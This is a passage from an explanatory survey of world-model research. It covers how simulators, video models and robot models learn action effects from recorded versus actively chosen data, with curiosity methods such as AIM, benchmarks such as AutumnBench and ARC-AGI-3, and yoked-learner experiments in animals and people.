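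The "prompted" column and the one after it show how often a model predicted the next text exactly. The "prompted" column gives the best result among seven general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, each shown three examples. The next column is for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, after training on the recordings. For the last column, seven agents each acted inside the trained model, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. The column gives the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment.

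| Environment | Recorded episodes | Prompted | Trained | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40,000 | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 40,000 | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 40,000 | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 70,000 | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 160,000 | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

At 98.6% accuracy per step, about a quarter of 20-step forecasts should contain an error. The high replay ratio for SciWorld suggests that many of these errors do no harm. TextWorld's 70.6% understates the model's accuracy because the same situation can be described in different words. The shop is harder to predict because no model can work out from past sessions what a new search will return. When Li and colleagues started the forecast from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

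Adding more recordings stopped helping after about 20,000 episodes in the three rule-based environments and after about 70,000 in the shop, but accuracy on tool calls was still rising at 160,000.

The models did worse with agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often takes pointless actions, the replay ratio in the shop was only 0.16. Li and colleagues therefore trained two models of SciWorld on 4,000 episodes each, one using only episodes from GPT-4o and the other using episodes from four different agents. They tested both models with four agents that appeared in neither training set. The average replay ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 with the mixed data, and the researchers conclude that varied behaviour is crucial.

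The reported figures support a narrower claim. The replayed actions succeeded almost equally often with both models (33.3% and 33.7%), and most of the rise in the average ratio came from GPT-4o-mini, which rarely succeeded. Training on mixed data more clearly improved predictions of how well each new agent would do. The model trained on GPT-4o data alone misjudged the new agents' success rates by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the model trained on mixed data.

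### Adding actions to a video model

Little of the world's video comes with a record of the actions behind it, so developers often train a model on plain video first and add actions later.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of internet videos, using more than a million hours of footage that included tutorials and clips of everyday actions. The network predicted an abstract numerical summary of each missing part instead of its pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

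They then froze this network and trained a second one on top of it with less than 62 hours of robot video, about 1/16,000 as much as the original footage. People had operated the robot arm by remote control, not always successfully. The recordings included the gripper's position in each frame, and the change in position from one frame to the next served as the action. The second network learned to predict the next frame's summary from the current frame's summary and this action.

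To use the model, the researchers gave the robot a picture of the goal. The program tried out many movements in the model, picked the one whose predicted result looked most like the goal, carried it out and planned again. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm always reached the target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved a cup to a new place in 80% and a box in 65%. For the moving tasks, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. A policy trained to imitate over a million robot recordings, including the whole data set from which the 62 hours came, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

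The range of recorded actions limited what the model could do. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the data. They also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model could only infer the robot's "left" and "forward" directions from the picture.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) measured how many labelled actions a video model needs. The researchers trained versions of their system, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video recorded by paid players. Each version saw all the video but received the mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. They scored each version by how closely its predicted frames matched the real ones. On this scale, a model with no action labels scores 0% and a model with all of them scores 100%. With 10 hours of labels, the score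 was 53% on one standard measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, about 4% of the footage, the scores rose to 85% and 100%.

So few labels are enough because the video already shows what can happen next. A model that has watched many doors open or stay shut needs only a few labelled examples to learn that pulling the lever opens the door. What it learns from the labels can also carry over to places where it has none. In another test, the model had action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape and unlabelled video of the game's two other worlds, which look very different. It still scored 76% and 80% in those worlds. But it did need the video, since its predictions for one of them were poor in an earlier trial that included no footage of that world.

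Another approach is to work out the missing actions from the video. An inverse model takes the frames before and after an action and infers what the player or robot did. This is often easier than predicting the future, since the result is already visible. For an earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, OpenAI trained an inverse model on the paid players' recordings and used it to label 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. VPT then learned to imitate the players in those videos.

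### A simulator made from recordings

Hafner and colleagues used Dreamer 4 as a simulator to train a policy by reinforcement learning on predicted frames and rewards. The policy played the real game only in the final test. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find one. VPT, which was trained on about 100 times as much data, rarely got beyond making sticks. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to find diamonds without human recordings, by playing the game for 100 million steps.

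Dreamer 4's training included two precautions against the bias that arises when people act on what they know. The researchers gave extra weight to recordings of players completing useful tasks when training the policy, but they trained the world model's predictions on an unselected sample, because a model trained on too many successes will predict success too often. They also prevented the predictions from depending on which task the player was pursuing, so that only the actions could influence them.

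To test how well Dreamer 4 simulated the game, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, digging a pit or riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of them, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the person placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill the scene with large structures that nobody had built. One likely reason is that players in the recorded data who place a few blocks usually place more, so Oasis predicted typical behavior instead of following this player's actions. Dreamer 4 mostly avoided this mistake, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

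*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026), a robot study, shows that the older problem persists. The researchers trained a model to predict the video that would follow a given series of robot movements. They trained one version only on successful demonstrations. For another, they reset a simulator to states from the demonstrations and ran different movements from there, whether or not those movements accomplished anything.

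The test used 160 new situations, with 16 different series of movements run from each. A prediction was right if the predicted video for a series was closer to its true outcome than to the other 15. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. The version trained on demonstrations was right 21.1% of the time, and the one trained on alternative movements 71.3%. With only two outcomes to choose from, the scores were 68.3% and 93.6%.

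The test somewhat favours the second version, which was trained on the same kind of movements used in the test. But a world model has to predict the effects of such movements too. The result agrees with a proof, covered in the next section, that narrow data limit how well a model can respond to actions. Both versions were passive learners. The researchers chose the alternative movements, so control over the data helped even though the learner did not adaptively choose its own data.

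### Scale

More data and larger models improve results. Assran and colleagues measured V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six tests of recognising objects and actions. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point, using a network about three times as large added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. In a separate comparison, filtering the largest source of video added 1.4 points, about as much as the elevenfold increase in the number of videos. These tests don't measure how well the network predicts the effects of a robot's movements.

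Yu and colleagues offer a more direct comparison for control. They further trained a general video model on 14,640 hours of video of robots and people handling objects, without action labels. This raised a robot policy's success on long simulated tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%. The extra training also made the model predict strictly forwards in time, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

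However, the model did not learn the effects of unfamiliar movements from passive video on this scale. The version that identified only 21.1% of outcomes came from the same research programme and had the same pretraining. Similarly, in the taxi experiment, training on ten times as many shortest routes did not improve performance on detours.

### Coverage left by people with a purpose

The random walks in Manhattan and the alternative robot movements are the clearest evidence that coverage matters, but people rarely act at random. Recordings of people acting on purpose can still have good coverage if the people differ from one another or make mistakes, as the careless operator of the combination lock did. Minecraft players wander, build and get lost, the robot recordings behind V-JEPA 2 include failures, and GPT-4o failed most of its science tasks. Such variation and mistakes probably helped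 all three world models, but only the study of text environments varied who was acting, and it found a modest effect.

Yu and colleagues found that wider coverage may help little if the model can ignore it. They trained inverse models to turn a video of a task into robot movements, then tested them on four tasks absent from their training, using videos from a separate model adapted to each task. One kind of inverse model also received the written instruction and the recent history. It succeeded in 44.5% of trials when trained on demonstrations alone, and adding alternative movements raised this only to 47.0%. The other kind received only the current state and the video, and adding the alternatives raised its success rate from 21.5% to 84.0%.

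A model that knows the task can often guess the next movement from the instruction, because in demonstrations the same task usually involves the same movements. After training on demonstrations alone, such a model succeeded 97.8% of the time on familiar tasks but never succeeded on two of the four new ones. Without the instruction and history, the model had to rely on the video, and it needed varied examples to learn which movement produces which change. The large gain therefore required both wider data coverage and removing the instruction and history from the model's inputs.

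### Structure built into the model

The effect of built-in structure is easiest to see when the learner takes no actions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting their suns, a total of 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it had never seen.

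They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance. They trained it further to output the force, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its answers elsewhere were poor. They also trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the correct law from the same kind of training.

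A model can predict orbits without representing forces, because planets move in ellipses and it can continue the curve. But predicting what would happen if a rocket pushed a planet off its path requires the forces. Recorded orbits contain no such pushes, so training on them never penalises a model that only continues curves.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, the boards it produced often had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal next moves. The network had apparently kept just enough of the position for its original task.

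Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, on a simpler set of simulated orbits. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. This made its forecasts more accurate than those of a network using bins.

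The network still represented orbits as ellipses when it received the last 100 positions. A linear formula could recover the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect), and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the researchers gave the network only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions. The orbits were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the network's structure.

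Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and gravity then determines the next step. With so little history, the network can't easily fit a curve, so it computes the force. But the researchers already knew this about gravity and built it in. They found that the network with the longer history made better long-range forecasts. They did not test whether the two-position network could predict the effect of a push.

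A model of the box with two buttons and a lamp would fail under the same restriction. After a press of *b* with the lamp off, the last two readings aren't enough to predict whether the next press of *a* will turn the lamp on.

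## World models that choose their own data

In almost all the studies in the last section, people decided what to record, including the alternative robot movements that improved predictions so much. A learner can decide for itself if its model provides a signal of where more data would help. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy to collect that data, using the signal as a reward. Researchers call such rewards curiosity or intrinsic motivation.

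### Signals that tell a learner where to look

Suppose somebody hangs a screen in the hall of the three-room building. It has 100 squares, and at every step each square turns black or white at random. Next to it is a new lever that, as far as the learner can tell, is equally likely to work every time or never. The learner has watched the screen for a long time and has pulled the sticky lever often enough to know its success rate of 0.7. Four common signals then have these values:

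| Signal | Random screen | New lever | Sticky lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 100 bits | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Disagreement among models | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Prediction error is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Every picture on the screen has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the prediction error is 100 bits however long the learner has watched. A learner that seeks out prediction error will stay in front of the screen and never touch the new lever. This is called the white noise problem.

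Disagreement, like the BALD score, compares several versions of a model. To measure it, the learner trains the versions from different starting values and takes the variance of their predictions. The variance is zero for the screen once all the versions predict 50% for each square. It is 0.25 for the new lever, because half of them predict that it will work and half predict that it won't.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error when the model learns from new data. The learner can measure it only after pulling the lever, so in practice it goes by where it has made progress recently. Expected information gain can be estimated before acting:

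I = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a)

Here H is entropy and w is the correct model. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the next state s′ after action a in state s. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew w. The difference is 100 − 100 = 0 bits for the screen and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the new lever.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, derived disagreement between models as an approximation to expected information gain. Their agent, Plan2Explore, used its world model to look for action sequences on which five small models would disagree, whereas earlier curious agents mostly received rewards for surprises only after encountering them. After about 1,000 episodes without task rewards, Plan2Explore could learn new control tasks inside its world model and nearly matched an agent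 that had received those rewards throughout.

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) argued that disagreement between models can also draw an agent to random noise, because large networks that learn complicated behaviour don't always converge on the same predictions. They used learning progress instead, comparing the current model's error with that of a slowly updated average of past models. Their agent stood in a virtual room and could only turn to watch different objects, one of which moved at random. It needed fewer observations than agents using other methods to learn seven of eight lifelike behaviours, such as chasing or hiding when looked at. These results cover only the best five of ten runs.

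### Why a model ignores the commanded action

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that robot world models trained on data collected by people often predict that a robot will succeed at its task when it actually fails. Such a model has learned what usually happens in the recordings, and its predictions depend too little on the movement it was given.

Suppose again that the caretaker pulls the lever nine times in ten when the first door is shut, and otherwise waits. A model that ignores the action and always gives the door a 90% chance of opening does only 0.47 bits per prediction worse than a perfect model. If the caretaker pulls 99 times in 100 and the model predicts 99%, the gap is 0.08 bits. If the caretaker always pulls, a model that always predicts the door will open does as well as a perfect one. Expert demonstrations are close to this extreme, because difficult tasks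 often allow only a narrow range of movements. Training on them therefore barely penalizes a model for failing to learn what the action does.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, turned this into a theorem. They score a model by how much its prediction error falls when it uses the action, compared with averaging its predictions over all the actions the policy might take. The theorem states that

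error without the action − error with the action ≤ I(A; S′ | S)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. It measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. For the caretaker who pulls nine times in ten, it is 0.47 bits. The proof shows that the gap between the two sides equals the model's average error in inferring the action from the two states. This error can't be negative, so the score can't exceed the mutual information.

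The paper's abstract calls this a ceiling for any model trained on the data, which is more than the theorem proves. Both sides of the inequality use the same states and policy. A model trained on the log of a caretaker who waits one time in 100 can score at most 0.08 bits when tested on that caretaker. But the log contains some waits, and a model that has learned from them that the door stays shut after a wait will score a full bit when tested on a visitor who pulls half the time.

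Bateman and colleagues tested a case like this in Four Rooms, a small grid world whose expert occasionally takes an unusual action. A model trained on 150 expert episodes predicted the expert's usual next step whatever action it received, while one trained on 300,000 episodes responded almost perfectly to the action it was given. A model can therefore learn the effects of actions from narrow data, though very slowly, as long as the data include those actions. If an action is missing altogether, the model can learn its effects only by generalising from other actions.

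### Action Influence Maximization

Bateman and colleagues designed their method, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), to collect data with higher mutual information. It gives each transition the reward

log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

Here β is how often the data so far contain action a in state s, and q is the probability that the action was a, given the states before and after it. The first two terms together are large when an action is rare in the data but has a recognisable effect. In the other two, d is how often state s appears in the data and ρ is how often it should appear, so they favour states that appear less often than they should. In the experiments, ρ was the same for all states.

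In the caretaker's log, the outcome always reveals the action, so q is 1. The first two terms give log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits for waiting and log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for pulling. In the idealised version of the method, the new policy multiplies each action's old frequency by the exponential of its reward (in natural logarithms). Pulling gets 0.9 × 1/0.9 and waiting gets 0.1 × 1/0.1. Both equal 1, so the collector will now pull half the time. The mutual information rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. An action that never appears in the old data would never be chosen, so the method has to start from data with some variety.

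The learner earns nothing from the first two terms by watching the random screen, since the pictures don't reveal what it did. But the neglected-state terms do reward watching the screen, because nearly every random picture is a state the learner has never seen.

A second theorem guarantees that each idealised update increases the mutual information, but it assumes that the learner can start from any state and knows all the frequencies exactly. The practical version, which has no guarantee, estimates the frequencies with neural networks and trains a policy to earn the reward while staying close to recorded behaviour. It keeps the policy close to the recordings because the estimated reward is also high in places where the robot arm would meet nothing of interest. It then uses the policy to collect 100 episodes, adds them to the data and repeats the cycle.

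Bateman and colleagues' main test was Push-T, in which a simulated robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The world model followed the design of Dreamer 4, and an expert program supplied the demonstrations. The researchers trained one model on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected by AIM over five rounds, and another on 300,000 demonstrations. Both then predicted video ten steps ahead while a weak imitator of the expert controlled the arm. They predicted the position of the arm's tip about equally well, although the first had about 85 times less data. None of the other collection methods, which included random movement and several kinds of curiosity, consistently improved this measure with 500 episodes.

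### How much of the gain comes from adapting

The factor of 85 partly reflects how little the extra demonstrations contributed. In a longer, 33-step test, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations got 26.7% of the arm tip's pixels right, and training on a hundred times as many raised this only to 27.5%. Adding AIM's 500 episodes to the original 3,000 demonstrations instead raised it to 48.5%.

The improvement was smaller on other measures. The table gives a combined score from the same longer test. At each step, this score counts only the arm tip or the block, whichever the model drew less accurately. The researchers used three policies to control the arm: the weak imitator, a version of it that made more mistakes, and a policy that pushed the block away from the target. "Recovery" data come from a policy that switches at random times between the expert and a random walk.

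| Training episodes | Weak imitator | Imitator with mistakes | Pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 20.3% | 37.8% | 14.7% |
| 300,000 expert | 22.4% | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 21.5% | 40.6% | 16.9% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 34.4% | 41.1% | 16.5% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM, reward never updated | 37.9% | 41.6% | 18.3% |
| 3,000 recovery | 26.6% | 46.6% | 22.6% |

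AIM clearly beat the other data only with the weak imitator. In the other two tests, 500 recovery episodes helped about as much, and 3,000 recovery episodes on their own did better than the expert data with AIM's additions. Collecting recovery data only requires someone to mix mistakes into the demonstrations, with no curiosity signal or feedback from earlier results.

The fifth row comes from a version that estimated the reward once, from the demonstrations, and used it to collect all 500 episodes. It scored at least as well as the full method in all three tests, although it was slightly worse on the arm tip alone in two of them. Updating the reward after each batch therefore seems to have contributed little. This version still adapts once, because its reward depends on what the demonstrations lack. A version that rewarded only neglected states, without the mutual information terms, also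 matched the full method on this score.

The same 500 episodes also helped a model they were not collected for, which used them as a fixed data set. When Bateman and colleagues added them to the 3,000 recovery episodes, the score with the weak imitator rose from 26.6% to 36.1%, while the other two scores hardly changed.

In Four Rooms, the best data came from taking random actions from random starting positions. AIM approached this result but did not match it. Random actions from a fixed starting position did much worse, so the advantage came mostly from starting the agent anywhere, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real building.

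The researchers trained only one model on each data set, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. All the experiments ran in simulation. AIM also needs a lot of extra computation because it keeps retraining the networks that estimate its reward.

### Robot play, hard branches and curiosity

Yin and colleagues worked with a real robot arm. A vision-language model proposed a task based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and a robot policy tried to do it. Unusual wording in the instructions made the policy behave less predictably, so the robot also missed, dropped and bumped into things. The system could run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

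The researchers compared six hours of this robot play with six hours of human demonstrations and six hours in which people moved the objects about freely. They measured how different the predicted video looked from the real one, for successful actions and five kinds of mishap. Averaged over these six categories, the error after robot play was about 12% lower than after demonstrations and 7% lower than after human play. Nearly all of the advantage over demonstrations came from mishaps such as missed grasps and slipping objects. Thirty hours of robot play reduced the error by about another 5%.

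The extra variety made the model more useful for judging other policies. Across 18 policies, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. The model trained on human play did worst here, even though people had deliberately varied their actions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human movements were too unlike those of the tested policies.

The robot collected data through play, in place of a human operator, but the world model's errors did not influence what the robot tried. The model was therefore a passive learner with a good logging policy. Yin and colleagues leave more targeted collection to future work.

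*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's errors to guide which Minecraft video it collects. It runs 32 copies of the game. In each copy, it tries eight short random action sequences from the same moment and measures the model's error on each. It then continues from one of them and trains the model on the result. When the scene is hard to predict, it picks a sequence whose action is relatively easy to predict, and when the scene is easy, it picks a harder one.

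The base model followed 24.0% of the commanded actions correctly. Training on randomly chosen branches raised this to 35.6%, and training on branches the method selected raised it to 39.3%. The score rose to 42.5% when the researchers also trained the model to distinguish the outcome of the selected branch from that of a similar-looking one. Selection takes somewhat more computation than random choice, because for every branch it continues, the method has to simulate seven others and discard most of that video.

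In a separate test, Miao and colleagues always chose the branch with the highest error, which did worse than random selection on all six measures. Action accuracy, for example, was 40.4%, compared with 48.6% for random selection. The result fits the white noise problem, although Minecraft has no literal static. The hardest branches may have been too unpredictable, or too far beyond the model's ability, to teach it much.

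In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) made the most direct comparison between curiosity and other ways of collecting the same amount of data. They trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks, then collected 50 episodes for each of ten new ones. To compute the curiosity score, they take the model's prediction of the next frame, which is a compressed description, turn it into a picture, and compress the picture again. If the result differs a lot from the original description, the model has probably predicted something unlike the scenes it was trained on. They divide the difference by the amount of movement in the scene, because otherwise busy scenes would always score highest. The agent uses the model to simulate several action sequences and carries out the one with the highest score.

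The planning score in the table shows how well a program could perform the new tasks by planning with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how many times larger the model's error becomes when the researchers shuffle the actions it receives. A model that ignores actions would have a value of 1.

| New data, 50 episodes per task | Planning score | Error with shuffled actions |
|---|---|---|
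| None | 0.276 | 1.29 |
| No movement | 0.163 | 1.55 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 2.00 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 2.00 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | 2.04 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 2.42 |

Data gathered by curiosity led to better planning than data from random actions, but did no better at making the model respond to actions. People playing freely produced the best data on both measures, though the expert's data tied with theirs in planning. The planning scores rest on only three episodes per task, and the recordings behind the last column came from experts and people, which favours models trained on similar data. The result is still encouraging for curiosity, which came close to the expert's planning score without anyone who knew how to do the tasks. Random data may have hurt planning because random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for a task.

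### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar world

In the experiments so far, models learned by updating their weights on new data. A trained AI system can also learn how an unfamiliar environment works while acting in it, by reasoning about what it has seen. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* using AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with unknown rules. Some resemble arcade games, and others imitate processes such as plant growth.

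The player first explores a world without reward for as long as it chooses, and can restart at any time. It then takes one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when one of the rules changes, or reaching a given arrangement of objects. The tests cover things the player may never have seen during exploration, so it can't rely on memory alone to pass them.

The researchers compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every world and on every kind of test. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. But the game kept running while people thought, whereas the models were under no time pressure.

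People and models also explored differently. Restarting and waiting each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions people used, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people often repeated much of what they had just done, like an experimenter who changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that restarting caused the better scores. The models often kept to their first idea of the rules even when later evidence contradicted it. Language models learning automata wasted questions in a similar way.

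These models are now out of date, and the gap has narrowed quickly on a newer benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal, and loses points for taking too many actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

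In *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), an AI agent playing these games writes its own world model as a Python program. The program tracks the game's hidden state and predicts the next grid after any action. The agent can test the program against every transition recorded so far, correct its errors, and use it to try out plans without taking real actions.

Several programs may fit everything that has happened so far. The agent can then look for an action on which their predictions differ and take it in the real game. For example, a third press of *a* would distinguish the two-state model of the box with the lamp from the three-state model. L\* does this systematically, but it can restart the machine and ask as many questions as it needs. In ARC-AGI-3, each test uses up an action that could have gone towards finishing the level.

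A program that fits the record perfectly is not always the most useful one, because it can still leave the agent unsure what the goal is. Lehmann and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games in four ways: with no written model, with a model that the agent wrote itself, with a separate builder that the agent could call when it wanted, and with automatic repair after every wrong prediction. Automatic repair produced programs that matched the recorded transitions much more accurately than the builder's programs did, but the agent scored 83.07 out of 100 with automatic repair and 88.49 with the builder.

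Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The models' average scores were at least 98.68 in every condition, even without a written model, so the remaining differences were in the number of actions and the cost. The two GPT-6.2 models took fewer actions when they had a written model. The Claude models wrote one only when something prompted them to, and they took fewer actions with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol completed all the public games in 6,626 actions for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had taken 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the official human baseline, at a cost of nearly $3,000.

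The agent chose its own actions in all four conditions, so Tycho measures what a written model adds to active learning, not how well the same agent would have learned the rules from a recording of someone else's game.

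## The same data with and without the choosing

One could test whether an agent such as Tycho's would have learned as much from somebody else's game by giving a second agent the complete record of the first one's moves and their results. Psychologists call this a yoked design. One learner chooses what to observe, and the yoked learner receives the same observations in the same order. If both learn equally well, the benefit of active learning comes entirely from the data it collects, and a learner could get the same benefit from a recording of a good active learner. If the learner that chooses learns more, something about choosing also matters.

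### Why choosing should make no difference

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible world w. After each observation, it multiplies this by the probability that w gives to what happened. After questions q₁ to qₙ with answers y₁ to yₙ, its belief in w is proportional to

P(w) × P(y₁ | q₁, w) × … × P(yₙ | qₙ, w)

Strictly, the likelihood should also include the probability that the chooser would ask each question if w were true. This probability is the same for every w, because a chooser that doesn't know w can base its questions only on earlier questions and answers, so it cancels out. A yoked learner with the same starting beliefs therefore ends up with the same beliefs as the chooser. For example, anyone who reads the record of a binary search knows the threshold as precisely as the learner who ran it.

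The yoked learner does have to know how the chooser picked the questions. In *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) give the example of someone who takes four red balls from a bucket of coloured ones and learns that all four are called "Dax". Suppose half the balls are red, and a teacher who knows the word drew four Daxes at random. All four would be red one time in 16 if every ball were a Dax, and every time if only red balls were, so the evidence favours "only red balls are Daxes" by 16 to 1. If the learner instead picked out four red balls and asked what they were called, the answers would be the same under both meanings, so the evidence favours neither. Children seem to be aware of the difference. In a 2007 experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, they applied a new word to fewer objects when a teacher had chosen the examples than when they had chosen the same ones themselves.

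The argument also requires both learners to start with the same beliefs and to update them without error. For example, a chooser that already knows how the first lever in the building works will pull only the second, so a yoked learner without that knowledge will learn nothing about the first.

### Kittens in a carousel

In the best-known yoked experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism carried the other along so that it saw equivalent scenery. They then tested both on the visual cliff, an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

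*Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020), a review of this research, describes a follow-up in which kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding. They later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other. Since the same kittens both passed and failed, general timidity can't explain the failure.

However, the two kittens in a pair received different data. The walking kitten experienced each change of view together with the movement that caused it, while the passenger got only the views, like a video model with no record of actions. Held attributed his results to the correlation between an animal's own movements and the changes it sees.

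Other researchers had difficulty repeating the experiment. In 1988, Walk and colleagues let some kittens watch toy cars racing round a track and let others steer themselves in a go-cart by raising their heads. Both groups learned to recognise depth without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. By the late 1970s, after many similar studies of people wearing distorting prisms, most researchers had already concluded that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't essential.

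### People learning from someone else's choices

In Markant and Gureckis (2010), *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, the yoked learners did see everything that the choosers saw. The researchers asked 180 students to learn which of two television channels an antenna would pick up, with each antenna drawn as a circle with a line through it. For half the students the channel depended on either size or angle alone, and for the other half on a combination of the two. The answers students received contained some noise. One group designed each antenna before finding out its channel, a second saw random examples of antennas for each channel, and each student in the third, yoked group saw the antennas that a student in the first group had designed. Everyone saw 128 examples.

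The choosers did best with both kinds of rule. As they learned, they designed more antennas near the boundary between the channels, where the answers are most informative. Yet the yoked students, who saw the same antennas, did no better than those who saw random examples. Choosers whose examples lay closer to the boundary scored higher, but among the yoked students this relationship disappeared, and with the single-feature rule it tended to reverse.

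A yoked student's score depended on how close the examples were to where that student thought the boundary was at the time. This suggests that an example helps people most when it tests their own guess. Markant and Gureckis modelled a passive student as someone who considers one rule at a time and remembers only the last four examples. Such a person may have forgotten a well-chosen example by the time it becomes relevant, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner keeps track of every possible rule and loses no information. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Choosers could look at an antenna for as long as they liked while designing it, but the others saw it for only a quarter of a second before the answer appeared.

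Choosing helped less when the rule combined size and angle. The choosers averaged only 75% correct, and their lead shrank as training went on. Markant and Gureckis attribute this to people strongly preferring single-feature rules and so choosing examples that tested the wrong kind of rule. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) reports a later experiment in which the results again depended on both the learner's role and the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage for active learners.

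In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the mismatch between the yoked learner's beliefs and the chooser's. They showed 95 children aged five to seven a series of experiments on how much water different objects displace. About half the children predicted each result themselves. The others saw predictions presented as a fictitious child's, which came from a Bayesian program that started with beliefs close to those of the child watching. None of the children chose the experiments, so they all had the same evidence.

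Pupils who made their own predictions scored 91% afterwards, compared with 81% for the others. On a test of applying the idea elsewhere, they scored 75%, compared with 67%. The evidence is weak, because the second difference was significant only on a one-tailed test and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. If the effect is real, it probably comes from motivation or deeper thought. That may be a good reason to let pupils make predictions, but it doesn't apply to a program that processes every record in the same way.

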